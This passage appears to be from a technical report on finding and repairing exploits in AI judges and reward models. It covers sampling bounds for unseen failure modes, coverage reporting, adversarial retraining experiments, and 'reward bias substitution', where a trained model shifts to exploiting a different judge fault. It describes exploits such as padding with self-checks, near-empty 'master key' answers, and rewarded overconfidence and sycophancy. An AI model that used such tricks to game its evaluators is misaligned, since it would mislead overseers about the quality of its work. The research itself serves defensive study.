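A simpler approach is to finish the archive search, fix the list of failure modes it found, and then draw a separate random sample of replies from the model that the judge will score, without using the archive. The developer counts how many show a failure mode that isn't on the list. If none of 300 do, the chance that the next reply shows an unlisted one is below 1%, at 95% confidence. If three do, the upper limit is about 2.6%.

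These limits hold only if the developer chooses the sample size in advance. A developer who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will be overconfident. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows stopping at any time.

The method works like a bet that the chance of a new failure mode is below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 after a reply with nothing new, and multiplies it by 0.1 after a reply with a new failure mode. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. If the chance is 10% or more, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Once it does, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance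 is below 10%. If no new failure modes appear, this takes 32 replies, compared with 29 for a sample size fixed in advance. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points, so it can recover from a run of early discoveries.

Reaching a useful limit can take a lot of data. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. Showing that the chance of a new failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a reliable label. Combining a cheap, imperfect labeler with occasional reliable checks reduced the reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

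The method also lets a developer oversample some customer questions, as long as the change in each question's probability is known and limited. If half the questions still come from ordinary traffic, no find needs a weight above 2. But the replies have to come from the model as it normally behaves, not from the archive search.

No random sample can rule out a failure that is very rare but very harmful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Optimizing against a judge makes this limitation much worse. A failure mode in just under 1% of replies would pass the test above but turn up in about 63% of best-of-100 draws. Training can make it even more common, so a developer should draw new samples as the model changes. The archive search is still needed because it looks for rare inputs that the judge overrates.

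### What an honest coverage report should contain

A coverage report should keep the different kinds of evidence separate. For the refund judge, it might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the search tested | Judge version, instructions, 300 questions, 20,000 queries |
| Map | 16 cells, chosen before the search |
| Visitation coverage | 16 cells, with between 40 and 2,900 tests in each |
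| Exploit coverage | 12 cells at any gain, 7 above 1 point, 2 above 3 points |
| Worst exploit found | 3.4 points in the first search, 3.9 in a second |
| Proven upper bound | None |
| Random sample | 3 of 300 replies showed an unlisted failure mode, so the limit is 2.6% |

The number of tests per cell shows whether an empty cell was tested enough to be evidence that the judge is sound there. The report should list the cells as well as percentages, because the number of cells that can be filled may be unknown. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that no general method can decide whether any input reaches a given piece of code, and a developer may be equally unsure whether any reply belongs in an empty cell.

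Shihab and Afrin recommend reporting results at several thresholds, along with the largest and median gains. They also advise calculating uncertainty by resampling whole problems, because edits to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Reporting a high percentile, such as the 95th, is also useful because the largest gain depends on a single edit. In their Qwen search, the 95th percentile of the best gain per problem was 0.097, about a third of the largest. With only 107 problems, even that figure was uncertain, ranging from 0.029 to 0.237.

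For most judges, the entry for a proven upper bound will be "none". The report should still include this entry, so that readers don't mistake finding exploits in 12 of 16 cells for a limit on how bad the next exploit could be.

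## Whether the failures found help to repair the judge

A developer can retrain the judge on the exploits a search finds. This adversarial training has made several kinds of judge harder to fool. It is less clear whether a diverse set of exploits repairs a judge better than a narrow one. The one experiment that compared an archive's exploits with other sets couldn't answer this, because its archive turned out not to be diverse.

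### Training on exploits

The usual method pairs each exploit with its honest counterpart, the correct answer it was made from, and trains the judge to score the honest one higher. Shihab and Afrin use this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repair}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{|A_+|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in A_+}\big[S(x')-S(x)+m\big]_+$$

Here $x$ is a correct solution, $x'$ is the exploit made from it, $A_+$ is the set of such pairs, and $S$ is the judge's score. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The margin $m$ is how far the correct solution's score should exceed the exploit's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the exploits count.

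If the correct solution scores 0.80, the exploit scores 0.86 and the margin is 0.10, the pair adds 0.16 to the sum. Once the correct solution leads by 0.10, the pair adds nothing and no longer affects training.

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$, keeps the judge's behavior stable on ordinary solutions. Without it, the judge could learn to mark down every solution that contains a self-check, including honest ones.

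### The repair experiment

Shihab and Afrin repaired the Qwen process reward model, with the mean of its step scores as the overall score, the rule that padding exploits. They searched 53 of the 107 problems for exploits to train on and kept the other 54 for testing. They repaired the model three times with different random seeds, then ran new attacks on each repaired model using the test problems and the same budget as before the repair.

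They also repaired the model with exploits from three other sources: random search, exhaustive search, and a search that kept only the strongest exploits. They ran each of these repairs twice.

| | Before repair | Archive exploits | Other three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems exploited, out of 54 | 8 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Average best gain | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 | Mostly 0.17 to 0.19 |
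| Ranking (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 | 0.937 to 0.949 |
| Calibration (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.342 | 0.365 to 0.385 | 0.390 to 0.402 |

The repair worked, but not completely. After training on the archive, the worst exploit still gained 53% to 64% as much as before.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen corrupted one, so the higher AUROC means the repaired models ranked solutions better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the truth, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The Brier score got worse because the repaired models gave higher scores to correct and corrupted solutions alike. The margin term doesn't prevent this, since raising both scores in a pair by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A developer who only uses the judge to pick the best of several answers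 may not mind, but one who uses a fixed pass mark would have to reset it. The scores were poor probabilities even before the repair, as a judge that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25.

In an earlier repair, Shihab and Afrin used a simpler loss that lowered the scores of known exploits, with no margin and no clean term. Exploits fell from 44 to 1 on school arithmetic and from 41 to 0 on harder problems. However, these counts didn't compare the same problems before and after the repair, so the later experiment is better evidence.

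The exploits from the other three sources did at least as well as the archive's, with only 13 training pairs compared with the archive's 20. The difference between two and four exploited problems is too small to show that the archive was worse, but nothing suggests that it was better. Shihab and Afrin accept this and credit the improvement to adversarial training rather than to the archive.

A further control, training on clean data alone, changed none of the reported results. The clean term appears to penalize departures from the model's original scores, and a model that starts with those scores has nothing to correct, so this control doesn't show what ordinary extra training would have done.

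The experiment also provides little evidence about diversity, because all 20 of the archive's exploits were verification padding, one of the map's five kinds of edit. It therefore compared four ways of collecting the same trick. Shihab and Afrin had also planned to hold out one kind of edit from training to see whether the repair would carry over to it, but every exploit in the training half belonged to that kind, which left nothing to train on. A test with new wordings was almost as uninformative, because those wordings fooled the original model on only two of the 54 problems.

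### Repairs that did not use an archive

Zhao and colleagues repaired prompted judges that were fooled by near-empty answers, which the researchers call master keys. They started with 160,000 graded answers, sampled 20,000 of them, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each question. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just announces what the solution will do, and labeled it wrong. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples and named the trained models Master-RMs.

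The smaller Master-RM accepted the ten master keys 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the model it started from. Most of that improvement came from training on the original 160,000 answers, since an existing judge trained from the same model on those answers alone accepted 1.1%. The examples added for Master-RM mattered more on open-ended reasoning questions, where they cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%. They did little harm to normal judging, as agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without.

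This result is some evidence that the repair doesn't need diverse examples. The added examples were all opening sentences, but the repair also worked on punctuation and on words in other languages. On the open-ended questions, acceptance of a blank answer fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. One kind of example may therefore be enough to repair a whole failure mode, though this doesn't show that it would repair a different one, such as a preference for padded wrong solutions. The main test also used ten fixed strings, and a fresh search of the repaired judge might have found others that it still accepts.

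*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own failures. A language model trained to give good responses proposes several likely next words, and REFORM picks the one that the reward model scores lowest. Repeating this produces a response that should be good but gets a low score. To get bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks the highest-scoring words.

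Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They kept the responses that reversed a ranking, added them to the training data with the right labels, and trained a new reward model. On one dataset, they added about 4,250 pairs to the existing 42,537.

They then tested the new model on responses changed in four ways: unnecessary length, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. It lost less accuracy than the original on average, although it did slightly worse on capital letters. It also did better than a competing method that used eight times as much data as the original. On unchanged responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, those drops are about three and nine pairs.

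REFORM comes closer than Master-RM to testing whether a repair carries over to other failures, because nobody designed the training examples around the four changes. But the generated responses may have included similar features by chance, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim the new model is robust in general.

Lai and colleagues used the biases found by BiasScope to make harder training data. They had a language model rewrite the worse answers in a standard set of preference pairs to show those biases. Then they trained two judges with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. The table shows error rates on RewardBench.

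| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Original pairs | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| Pairs with rewritten worse answers | 13.3% | 20.3% |

Most of the apparent benefit comes from comparing the judges with ones trained on the original pairs, which made both judges worse. Compared with no extra training, the gain was only about one percentage point, and errors on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2% for Mistral and from 13.5% to 15.4% for Llama. RewardBench was also the dataset in which BiasScope had found the biases. Lai and colleagues measured general accuracy, not whether the judges still had each bias, so the result doesn't show which faults the training repaired.

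### When a repair moves the problem

If the developer repairs only the refund judge's policy-number fault, a chatbot trained against the judge can switch to promising callbacks. The callback fault is no worse than before, but the chatbot didn't learn to exploit it while the policy-number fault earned higher scores.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution* and show it occurring in training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, a common remedy for length bias. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty.

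| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the repair a success.

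Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem or overcorrects, even if the responses have perfect quality labels. Their proof keeps the judge, the repair and the test set fixed and varies only the starting model that is trained against the judge. The test scores are therefore identical, but after training, the repair succeeds with one starting model and moves the problem or overcorrects with others.

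The developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the trained models before and after the repair, including on features that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this evidence.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), but a developer can rule out substitution only among the tracked features. This limit is the best argument for a diverse map. If the archive also holds the callback exploit, the developer can see that training may shift to it after the policy-number repair. Searching again after the repair would show whether retraining has made other faults worse, an effect Shihab and Afrin call spillover.

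However, Lamparth and colleagues found the rise in confidence without a map, by tracking a few features that researchers already knew about, so a map helps only if it contains faults that a developer wouldn't have thought to track. A map also describes the judge, while substitution happens in the model trained against it, so the developer still has to train a model and check it for substitution.

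### Repairing several biases at once

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a broader repair works better. Its method edits only the reward model's last step, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. It corrects separately for several named features, such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, the method picks the features that seem to influence the scores most.

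Across five reward models, applying one correction raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points. Applying up to four together raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. A limit of two corrections did nearly as well as a limit of six.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models against one of the edited reward models. Both were less wordy and less sycophantic than models trained against the unedited version, and their quality ratings were similar or better. The main results don't cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, which the length penalty had made worse. The method also corrects only features that someone has already named, so it can't show whether correcting faults found by a search would help further.

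Some faults resist this kind of correction however many a developer finds. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for responses with and without a bias, which gives a direction $p$. They then removed the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, and it reduced position bias in some of the models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. The correction could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

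Fein and colleagues also found that some repairs overcorrected. Developers had trained several newer reward models not to favor long answers, and these models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A search that only adds padding would miss this failure, so a new attack on a repaired judge should also try edits in the opposite direction.

### A test that would decide it

A fair test needs a judge with several different failure modes, and the Qwen process reward model did not show several under the attacks tried. Suppose the refund judge has ten failure modes, each with plenty of confirmed exploits. The developer sets two aside and makes several training sets of 160 pairs each from the other eight.

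| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 160 exploits of one failure mode |
| Strongest | The 160 largest gains, whatever their failure mode |
| Diverse, from the archive | 20 exploits of each of eight failure modes |
| Diverse, without the archive | The same mix, collected by random search and sorted afterwards |
| Ordinary | 160 ordinary pairs of right and wrong replies |

If the diverse sets from the archive and from random search both improve the judge more than the narrow set does, variety helps, but the archive is only one way to get it. If the archive's set also improves the judge more than the random-search set does, the archive adds a benefit beyond variety. The ordinary set shows how much any extra training would help.

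The developer trains a copy of the judge on each set, using the same loss and number of steps, then runs new attacks on every copy with equal budgets. Shihab and Afrin's protocol for such a test requires new problems, wordings and random seeds, along with a language model that can invent edits outside the map. It also requires measuring ordinary judging, because a judge could avoid being exploited by rejecting everything.

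The results on the two held-out failure modes matter most. If the diverse sets reduce those exploits more than the narrow set does, variety helps the judge resist exploits that were not in the repair data. If all the sets reduce them equally, an attack that takes little compute is enough. The developer should repeat the test with different pairs held out, because if the two failure modes share a cause, a repair that fixes only that cause would look general.

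The last step is to train a chatbot against each repaired judge and check whether the chatbot has switched to exploiting another fault, since attacks on the judge alone can't show that.

The test also has to be much larger than the one on 54 problems. A developer would need about 550 problems per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a judge that is exploited on 8% of problems and one that is exploited on 4%. Fewer might be enough if every judge is tested on the same problems.
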